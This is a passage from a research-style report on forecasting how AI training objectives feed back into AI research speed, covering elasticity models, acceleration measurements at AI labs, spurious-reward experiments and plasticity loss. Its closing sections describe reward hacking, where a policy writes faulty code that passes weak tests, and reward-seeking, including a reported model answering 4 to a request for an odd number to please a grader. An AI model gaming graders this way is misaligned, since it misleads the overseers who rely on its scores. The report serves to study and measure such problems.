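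A checkpoint that responds weakly may still be worth using if it is valuable for other reasons. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called Rejuvenation, which blends an over-tuned model with its base model and resets selected neurons to restore the tuned model's ability to learn. Repeating the short test afterwards would show whether the repair had worked.

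## Estimate the feedback from one generation of models to the next

A short test training run shows how a checkpoint responds to more training, but a model affects the next generation mainly through research. Better AI assistants can help people find better training methods, which can produce a more capable model that is itself a better assistant. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop as a chain of elasticities.

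### From research to efficiency to capability

Algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles when developers learn to reach the same capability with half the training compute. When research gets no help from AI, how fast A rises depends on the number of researchers and on A itself. Past improvements can provide tools for finding new ones, but they also use up the easiest ideas.

The relevant elasticity is the percentage change in the yearly improvement when A is 1 per cent higher and the number of researchers stays the same. If A doubles, the yearly improvement must also double for A to keep growing at the same percentage rate. With an elasticity of 0.5, the yearly improvement rises only by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the growth rate falls by 29 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.2, it rises by a factor of 2.30, so the growth rate increases by 15 per cent. Growth then speeds up without extra staff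 or compute, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar findings for software and AI algorithms, including an analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at the research organisation Forethought.

AI assistance adds a longer path. Higher efficiency raises capability, C, for the same training compute, and higher capability speeds up the improvement of A. In an invented example, raising A by 1 per cent raises C by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of C raises the yearly improvement by 0.3 per cent. The elasticities multiply because the extra capability is what acts on research, so this path contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The same rise in A also has its direct effect on research, say 0.2, and the two contributions add:

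total elasticity = direct effect of A on improvement + (effect of A on C × effect of C on improvement)

Here the total is 0.8, so growth in A slows unless outside inputs keep growing. If the direct effect were 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate, even though neither path alone exceeds 1.

Because the links in a path are multiplied together, one link near zero can also bring the feedback through the whole path close to zero. If every new idea needs a large experiment and the company has no spare chips, a more capable assistant adds little to research, even if better algorithms greatly improve the assistant. A shortage of human judgement, training data or compute to run the assistants could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues also model loops through revenue and data, which can ease some of these shortages.

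### Narrow and broad capabilities

A training objective affects the feedback between generations through the kind of capability it produces. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the next generation of models. Rewarding a model for faster training code could therefore strengthen the feedback without changing the model's legal advice, while rewarding it for better legal advice could leave the feedback unchanged.

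The narrow condition for self-sustaining acceleration is the one above, with narrow capability in place of C. Broad capability accelerates only if it keeps benefiting from better algorithms:

narrow total + percentage change in the effect of A on broad capability, per 1 per cent rise in A > 1

Suppose the narrow total is 1.1, but the effect of A on broad capability shrinks by 0.3 per cent with each 1 per cent rise in A. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but the broad total is only 0.8, so growth in broad capability slows. This could happen if better algorithms were enough to make models excellent at optimising code, while other skills depended on data that nobody had collected.

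Benchmarks may measure narrow capability better than usefulness in research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that benchmark scores imply models can complete 80 per cent of the time with the length they managed inside AI companies. The implied length was 33 times the observed length at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. A constant ratio would not affect growth rates, but Naam also finds that the observed length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. If that is right, a given gain in benchmark scores may now bring a smaller gain in research usefulness than it used to.

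The split between narrow and broad is a simplification, because gains on one side can carry over to the other. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while optimising for benchmarks, discovers how models can learn from far fewer examples, which would help almost every skill.

### Why progress on one component gives only a spurt

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Repeatedly halving that cost has a shrinking effect on the total:

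| Cost of the process AI improves | Total cost | Gain in overall efficiency from the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | – |
| 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 12.5 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 6.25 | 56.25 | 11% |

Overall efficiency can at most double, because the other process still costs 50 units. In this model, the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the improved process equals that process's share of the total cost. That share falls from 50 to 11 per cent in the table, and the feedback weakens with it. The total elasticity can start above 1 and soon drop below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because a component reaches its limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast.

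In one reported test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

AI's usefulness also varies widely between research tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) gives a completion rate of 35 per cent for launching training runs. For broader categories of work, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for infrastructure.

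A researcher might split the working day equally between monitoring runs and writing code for running models. If every success saved all the time on that task, and every failure saved none, the remaining work would take 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 48 per cent of the original time. Writing code would account for 78 per cent of what remained. An objective that made agents perfect at monitoring would cut the remaining time by about a fifth, and later improvements in monitoring would save no more time. OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

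A forecaster should therefore ask which research tasks an objective improves and how much time those tasks still take. Success rates alone can mislead, partly because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that some of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

### Replace the model with three measurements

To apply the model to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI assistants and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. They assume that extra effort has the same effect on algorithms wherever it comes from, which lets them use the history of human research to predict the effect of AI research. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes

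return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises after a lasting 1 per cent rise in effort. It already includes the direct effect of past improvements on new ones, so nothing needs to be added to the product. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return equals the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency and effort to be tripling each year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

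They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across models trained with different amounts of compute, the index rises by about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 7 points for each tripling. They assume that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute, so the third term is also 6.5.

The effect of capability on research effort is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Early estimates of the benefit from such tools were not clearly above zero, and Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 per cent per point. The product is therefore

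1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

Using natural logarithms throughout would make it 0.56. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, the middle term would have to reach 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, for acceleration to sustain itself, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. In a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists behind the calibration call it "very loose" and say that the link from capability to algorithmic progress is the most uncertain.

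Below the threshold, a change of objective can still have a lasting effect. Suppose a new objective adds one index point and developers use it for every later model. The extra point raises research effort, which raises efficiency and eventually adds another 0.59 points. Those add about 0.34 points, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 points. If doubling research effort doubles the speed of improvement, half of the extra 1.4 points arrives after about 18 months. An objective used for only one generation would boost research only temporarily, and the lead would fade.

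An objective could also change the loop itself. Suppose an objective made each gain in efficiency yield 20 per cent more index points. The last term would rise from 6.5 to 7.8 and the product to about 0.70, which is still below 1. A lasting one-point gain would then grow to about 3.4 points instead of 2.4.

This calculation is valid only if the additional points are as useful for research as the old ones. If the objective only taught models to do better on the index's tests, the last term would rise by 20 per cent, but each point would add 7.5 per cent to research effort instead of 9, so the product would stay at 0.59. A developer therefore needs to measure the effect on research before including a benchmark improvement in the calculation.

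### Test the return to research

The return of 1 depends on two rough growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and substituting them while effort still triples gives these results:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.83 | 0.49 |
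| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| 10 times (all stages, a later estimate) | 2.10 | 1.23 |

The highest estimate puts the product above 1, but it is hard to reconcile with the slope of 6.5. Training compute has grown four to five times a year, and combined with a tenfold rise in efficiency, that implies a gain of about 25 index points a year. The research group Epoch AI puts the actual trend since late 2024 at 14 points, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured 16.4 for the best models since August 2025. Tripling efficiency implies about 17 points, which is much closer to these measurements. For a tenfold rise to match 14 points, the slope would have to be about 3.7, which would reduce the product to 0.69.

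The calculation also assumes steady growth. If efficiency is growing faster each year, current research effort is more than enough to sustain the present rate, so the true return is higher than the ratio of the two growth rates. Underestimating the growth of effort has the opposite effect and makes the estimated return too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had risen 100-fold in six months. If such assistants made up 10 per cent of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year while everything else tripled, total effort would grow more than fourfold, and the ratio would be 0.76 instead of 1.

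If AI could replace human researchers completely, better algorithms would also let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if those AI researchers can readily make up for a lack of experimental compute, growth becomes explosive whenever the return to research is above 1, regardless of the other two terms. The estimates of this return in the table lie on both sides of 1, which helps explain why full automation remains a serious worry even though Cunningham and colleagues find no self-sustaining acceleration at present. Whitfill and Wu describe the earlier evidence on this return as imperfect and mixed.

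Their own study uses the elasticity of substitution to measure whether AI labour can make up for a lack of compute. The elasticity is above 1 if one input can largely replace the other and below 1 if research needs both. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight, and labour increases 100-fold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2.58, research effort rises about 35-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 it less than doubles, and with an elasticity of zero it doesn't rise at all.

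Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate is 2.58 if all research compute is treated alike. But experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive relative to wages, because those models grew so much. Counting these experiments instead of raw compute gives an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

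The data, 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The second ratio of research to training compute is 27 times the first, though the two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimated elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the decade could.

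### Test the link from efficiency to capability

The value of 6.5 depends on treating better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has instead been faster for large training runs than for small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = T × (the smaller of A and T)

T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute, so the last term drops to zero and the loop stops.

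This may partly reflect what researchers chose to work on. Companies with fast-growing compute had good reason to look for methods that suit large runs. If their compute were fixed, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

The slope has another problem if models trained with more compute also tended to be newer and better designed. It would then include some of the benefit of better algorithms as well as the effect of compute. In the earlier coding example, pretraining on better text similarly inflated the apparent value of a test score.

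### Test the effect on research effort

Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the middle term from a company's budget. A company that minimises its costs will spend on each input until another dollar buys the same amount of research anywhere. An input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when the company uses 1 per cent more of it. For AI assistants, this gives

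effect of capability on research effort = value of one index point × AI assistants' share of research spending

Older estimates put the value of one index point at 0.15 to 0.3, so a one-point gain is worth as much as having 16 to 35 per cent more assistants of the same quality. To reach the threshold of 0.15, assistants would have to take up just over half of research spending if a point is worth 0.3, and all of it if a point is worth 0.15. Even to reach the calibrated threshold of 0.09, they would have to take up 30 to 60 per cent.

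Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share. They assume it is still low compared with the shares of human labour and experimental compute. If so, budgets imply feedback weaker than 0.59. But a budget reflects what managers believed when they set it, so spending shares can lag when AI assistants improve quickly. The estimate of an index point's value is also out of date and combines studies of different tasks.

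Productivity reports are the main alternative. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew of past studies in which people overestimated the benefit. In one such study from 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

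The amount of code written is also a weak guide to research output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under several economic models, this increase implies that coding agents at least doubled researchers' output, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

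*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports a more useful survey by OpenAI, in which 101 members of its research organisation said what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of their compute. These answers compare agents with the other inputs to research, so they can be converted into a gain in total effort if the share of each input is known.

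The table does this, assuming that labour accounts for a third of research spending and compute for the rest. It treats every gain as if it came from the same 16 index points, which is only approximately true:

| Evidence | Gain in research effort | Gain per index point | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineers' fourfold gain, applied to all research effort | 4.0 times | 9.1% | 0.59 |
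| Upper figure in METR's survey, applied to all research effort | 2.0 times | 4.4% | 0.29 |
| Anthropic engineers' fourfold gain, applied to labour only | 1.6 times | 2.9% | 0.19 |
| OpenAI staff: agents worth 30% of compute | 1.3 times | 1.5% | 0.10 |
| OpenAI staff: agents worth 40% of the team | 1.2 times | 1.1% | 0.07 |

The first row is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold gain "very likely to be an overestimate" and note that labour is only part of research. The last two rows could also be too high. A team can do without some of its staff or chips more easily for three months than permanently, so people may have offered more than the agents are worth in the long run.

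All these figures are averages over a long period, and the effect per point has probably been rising. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A doubling of research effort would meet the threshold only if it came from fewer than about five index points. Anthropic's models have recently been gaining about 29 points a year on its own version of the index. If the doubling took three months, it came from about seven points. That is 10 per cent per point, which would give a product of 0.65.

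These numbers came from informal polls, and most of the gain again applied to labour. METR (2026) had already judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

### What Anthropic's faster progress shows

One direct way to estimate the feedback is to check whether capability growth has sped up. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and that other causes were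 more important in late 2025.

Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different treatments of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that informed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

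If METR is right about the cause, the assumption of steady growth no longer holds at Anthropic. Total growth rose from about 15 to 29 index points a year. If growth in training compute added 10 points a year both before and after the change, the contribution of better algorithms and data rose from about 5 points to 19. A return to research calculated from earlier, steadier years may no longer apply.

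The pace can double even if the product stays below 1. In the model, steady capability growth is 1 ÷ (1 − product) times what it would be without feedback from AI. If the product rose from 0.2 to 0.6, this multiplier would rise from 1.25 to 2.5, and capability growth would eventually settle at twice its earlier rate, with staff and compute growing as before. METR saw no sign of important bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's caution that its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

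It is also unclear whether the change was entirely faster growth or partly a one-off jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) refits METR's graph and finds that the data match quite well with a jump at the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If so, less of the acceleration would carry forward to later models.

A rival explanation is that a change in training caused most of the faster growth. After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's index growth roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain OpenAI's faster growth. Anthropic's growth showed no similar change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited later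 from the same kind of training.

OpenAI's pretraining results support part of this account. The error of its pretrained models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. Comparisons of pretraining error are imperfect, since models can divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's recent growth of 16.4 index points a year is also only about a sixth above the industry trend, despite its heavy use of agents. However, its agents began working more total hours than its human researchers only in about June 2026, so much of any benefit may still be to come.

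The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If reasoning training caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, growth should stay near its new rate, or slow once the method yields little further improvement. If AI assistance caused it, better assistants could speed up growth again. Both explanations could be true, because reasoning training probably made the assistants more useful.

This comparison is the closest available evidence of how one training objective affected the feedback loop, but it does not isolate the effect because OpenAI and Anthropic changed many other things at the same time. It also covers only the growth of capability, not the links in the loop that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues report no measurement for any particular objective. They recommend a randomised trial of how much additional capability raises research productivity.

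A company could extend such a trial to objectives by training two models from the same checkpoint with different rewards, assigning them to research teams at random and comparing the teams' progress. But if output varied between teams with a standard deviation of 50 per cent, reliably detecting a 10 per cent difference would take about 400 teams with each model. If every team used both models on many short tasks, the trial would need far fewer people, but it would leave out slower work such as choosing a research direction, where OpenAI's researchers still think they have an advantage over AI.

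## Check for channels inside training

Estimates at all three horizons start from a measured gain, such as a rise in a test score. Part of that gain may come from the training procedure rather than from what the reward measures. Training can also change how easily the model learns afterwards, or raise the model's reward without teaching the intended skill. A developer can't detect any of this from a current score and has to test for each possibility separately.

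### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. They changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. The model started with a score of 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| An answer earns a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| It is correct | +29.1 |
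| It matches the model's own most common answer before training | +27.1 |
| It matches a chosen wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| It puts a final answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

The covariance formula predicts no average gain from the coin-toss reward, because that reward is unrelated to success. The observed gain must therefore come from something the formula leaves out. Uninformative rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested.

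Part of Qwen's gain came from using Python code in more of its answers. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained Python, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were correct 61 per cent of the time, and the rest only 28 per cent. Random rewards raised the share with code to about 96 per cent. If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, this shift would have raised the score by about 10 points, or half the total gain. Making the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python added 15 points without any training. But code can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score just as much when the researchers rewarded only those without Python.

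### Clipping, starting accuracy or leaked answers

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards would strengthen a useful habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, once a token's probability has risen by more than that, rewards no longer raise it but penalties still lower it, so random rewards push it back down on average. If the probability has fallen by more than 20 per cent, they push it back up. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20 per cent, because that would take it above 1, so it only ever gets the upward push. Random rewards would then reinforce whatever the model already tends to do.

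When the researchers switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably produced a gain, though some runs still improved. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to clipping and say they do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report the opposite pattern for the same model. Its score often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

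They propose that the model's starting accuracy matters instead. If c of the G answers in a group are correct, random rewards deprive the correct answers, on average, of this much advantage (before dividing by the standard deviation):

damage = c × (G − c) ÷ G

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when eight are correct and 0.94 when either 15 or only one is correct, so low damage isn't specific to accurate models. The damage also equals the advantage that correct rewards would have provided, so correct answers get no advantage on average at any level of accuracy. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for accurate models, but not why they improve.

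Experiments by Chen and colleagues give the idea more support. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before training broke down. A weaker Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters showed no comparable gain. However, they note that the Llama model's base and its teacher both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so leaked test data could explain the Llama model's gain.

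*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested directly for leakage by giving models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model completed any questions from LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems. The researchers then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain.

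Evidence from inside the model fits this account. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that training Qwen on wrong answers made the MATH-500 solutions more predictable to it, while the full text of questions and answers became less predictable. Neither Llama nor OLMo showed this split. The researchers could strengthen or suppress the effect on leaked tests by adjusting particular neurons. But they classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

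Leaked answers probably explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but they can't explain every gain from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues measured gains on newly generated problems. Their experiment with identical answers suggests that starting accuracy isn't the full explanation either. The cause matters for a forecast because a memorised answer doesn't help with new problems, while a better answer format may still help in the next stage.

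### Subtract a random-reward run

A developer can measure the part of a gain that doesn't depend on the reward's content by repeating the training with random rewards. Suppose the same correct reward gives these gains on two models:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards | +24 | +6 |
| Random rewards | +18 | 0 |
| Difference | +6 | +6 |

Knowing which answers are correct adds 6 points to each model's score. Without the second row, the reward would appear to work four times as well on the first model as on the second. A developer who tested only the first model and expected the same 24-point gain from the second would overestimate it by 18 points.

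A developer who only wants to know which of two rewards works better on the first model doesn't need the random run. If another reward adds 21 points, the difference is 3 whether or not the developer subtracts 18 from both gains. The random run matters when the only comparison is with the untrained checkpoint, or when the developer wants to apply the result to another model or a later stage. The subtraction also assumes that the two parts of the gain simply add together, which becomes less plausible as scores approach their maximum.

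Subtracting the gain from random rewards also protects against a badly measured starting score. In Shao and colleagues' results, correct rewards raised Qwen's score by 29.1 points and random ones by 21.4, a difference of 7.7. *Spurious Rewards*, a summary on the research blog of the chip company Graphcore, reports a claim that Qwen's true starting score was 64.3 per cent, not 49.4. The gains would then shrink to 14.2 and 6.5 points, but the difference would still be 7.7. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat a good prompt, which requires no training. Part of the problem is the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much better without its official chat template, and that much of its gain from training only brought it back to that level.

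The comparison run should use the same prompts, number of steps and learning rate. Coin tosses almost never give all 16 answers the same reward, so unlike correct rewards, they update the policy even on problems that it always or never solves. Shuffling the correct rewards among the 16 answers avoids this, because identical rewards stay identical when shuffled.

Results vary a great deal between random-reward runs, so one run is not enough. If results under each reward have a standard deviation of 10 points, eight runs of each give a standard error of 5 points for the difference, which is too large to establish a 6-point effect. The final test should use problems written after the model's training data was collected, so that leaked answers can't help. On the 2025 AIME, which postdates Qwen's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between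 −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Changes in the ability to learn

Training can raise a model's score while making the model harder to improve. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning on conversations, however, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on reasoning and general questions. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to be the cause.

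To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to each model's parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more its prediction error rose, and the same happened when they fine-tuned the models with a fixed learning rate. Longer pretraining improves the starting model but makes changes to its parameters more damaging, and eventually the extra damage exceeds the improvement. Smaller changes reduce the damage but limit what the model can learn.

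The effect didn't appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because the model had less training relative to its size. OLMo-1B got worse after about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-7B was trained on only about 430. The K2 Team's largest model was trained on about 45, including mid-training, but Llama-3-8B was trained on nearly 1,900. The risk may therefore be greatest for small models that developers train for a long time to make them cheap to run, although the threshold may differ with model size.

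Much of the damage in these experiments came from forgetting old skills. "Loss of plasticity" is a different problem, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things. Researchers have known of it for more than two decades. Earlier work found it in smaller networks, and in 2024 Dohare and colleagues showed it in image-recognition networks trained for a long time on changing data.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for plasticity loss in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding vocabulary tables. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its error fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never learned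 Vietnamese.

At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, but eventually every model became slower to learn it. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models, but only after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens, for one with 83 million parameters. Doubling the parameters less than doubled the delay. The problem also appeared when the languages were mixed throughout training, as they usually are in practice.

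These results make it likely that larger models lose plasticity too if they train for long enough, but they don't show that current training runs reach that point. The largest model in the study has less than a thousandth as many parameters as the K2 Team's model. The researchers also found no single internal measurement that explains the loss of plasticity, so a developer can't yet replace a training test with a quick inspection of the parameters.

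Later learning can also depend on settings that barely affect the current score. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every parameter slightly after each update. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different amounts of it and then fine-tuned them on six reasoning tasks. The table shows the best of the values they tried:

| Model and tokens per parameter | Weight decay with lowest pretraining error | Weight decay with best score after fine-tuning |
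|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion, 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion, 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion, 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every row except the second, a developer who minimised pretraining error would have chosen a worse starting point for fine-tuning, so pretraining error fails the surrogate condition here.

### Match the checkpoints, then train them

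A developer can test for this channel by giving the same further training to checkpoints that match on every predictor in use. Mao and colleagues, for example, matched two OLMo-2 checkpoints on score alone.

Suppose a developer uses pass@64 to predict later gains and wants to compare an old objective with a new one. They pick a checkpoint from each run with a pass@64 of 60 per cent and train each checkpoint for 1,000 steps, repeating this several times. The final score averages 48 per cent for the old objective's checkpoint and 42 per cent for the new one's. Their equal pass@64 predicted equal scores, so the new objective has a side channel with an effect of −6 points. If the new objective would normally raise pass@64 by 4 points, and each of those points adds 0.5 points to the final score, its estimated total effect is 4 × 0.5 − 6 = −4 points.

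Checkpoints matched on pass@64 may have needed different amounts of training to reach it. The test therefore measures only the side channel, not the objective's whole effect, which is why the estimate above has two parts.

Checkpoints can also match by luck. If the developer searches through many noisy scores for a pair that agree, the true values may differ, and the better checkpoint will then seem to learn better. The developer can guard against this by measuring pass@64 again on new samples after choosing the pair. The developer should also repeat the later training at several learning rates. If the new objective's checkpoint falls behind only at the highest rate, it is probably more sensitive to large steps, and taking smaller ones can avoid much of the loss.

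### Reward without the intended skill

Even if the model learns exactly what the reward encourages, the reward may not measure the skill the developer wants. A program that checks answers can reject correct ones (false negatives) and accept wrong ones (false positives). If s is the true success rate, m the share of correct answers the grader rejects and f the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

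average reward = s × (1 − m) + (1 − s) × f

Suppose a coding grader rejects 5 per cent of correct programs and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones. A policy with a true success rate of 40 per cent earns an average reward of 0.44. If training raises its success rate to 45 per cent and the error rates stay the same, the reward rises only to 0.48. Constant errors therefore make progress look slightly smaller than it is. If the grader decided by coin toss, it would accept half of all programs, correct or wrong, and the average reward wouldn't depend on the success rate.

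Training can also change the error rates. If the policy learns to write wrong programs that pass weak tests, f might rise to 40 per cent. The average reward would then reach 0.65, a gain of 21 points when the real improvement is 5. This is reward hacking, and it also inflates a benchmark score if the benchmark has the same weaknesses as the training grader.

The effect on a forecast depends on how the next stage is graded. If it keeps the same weak tests, rewards may keep rising, and the checkpoint will seem to respond well to training. A stricter grader would give the policy a much lower starting score than the forecast assumed. Over a longer period, a model that writes convincing but faulty research code could slow the team building its successor, even if the model's test scores are excellent.

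The developer can check for this by regrading a sample of answers from each checkpoint with a second, more thorough grader, such as an expert or a larger set of hidden tests. If the sample includes 200 wrong programs and the training grader accepted about 40 per cent of them, the estimated acceptance rate is accurate to within about 7 percentage points. Each checkpoint needs a new sample, because an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the rate once the policy has learned to exploit the grader.

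### A habit of working out what the grader rewards

Some reward hacks are narrow, such as always skipping difficult tests. A model can also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and acting on it, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an OpenAI model in training. The user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

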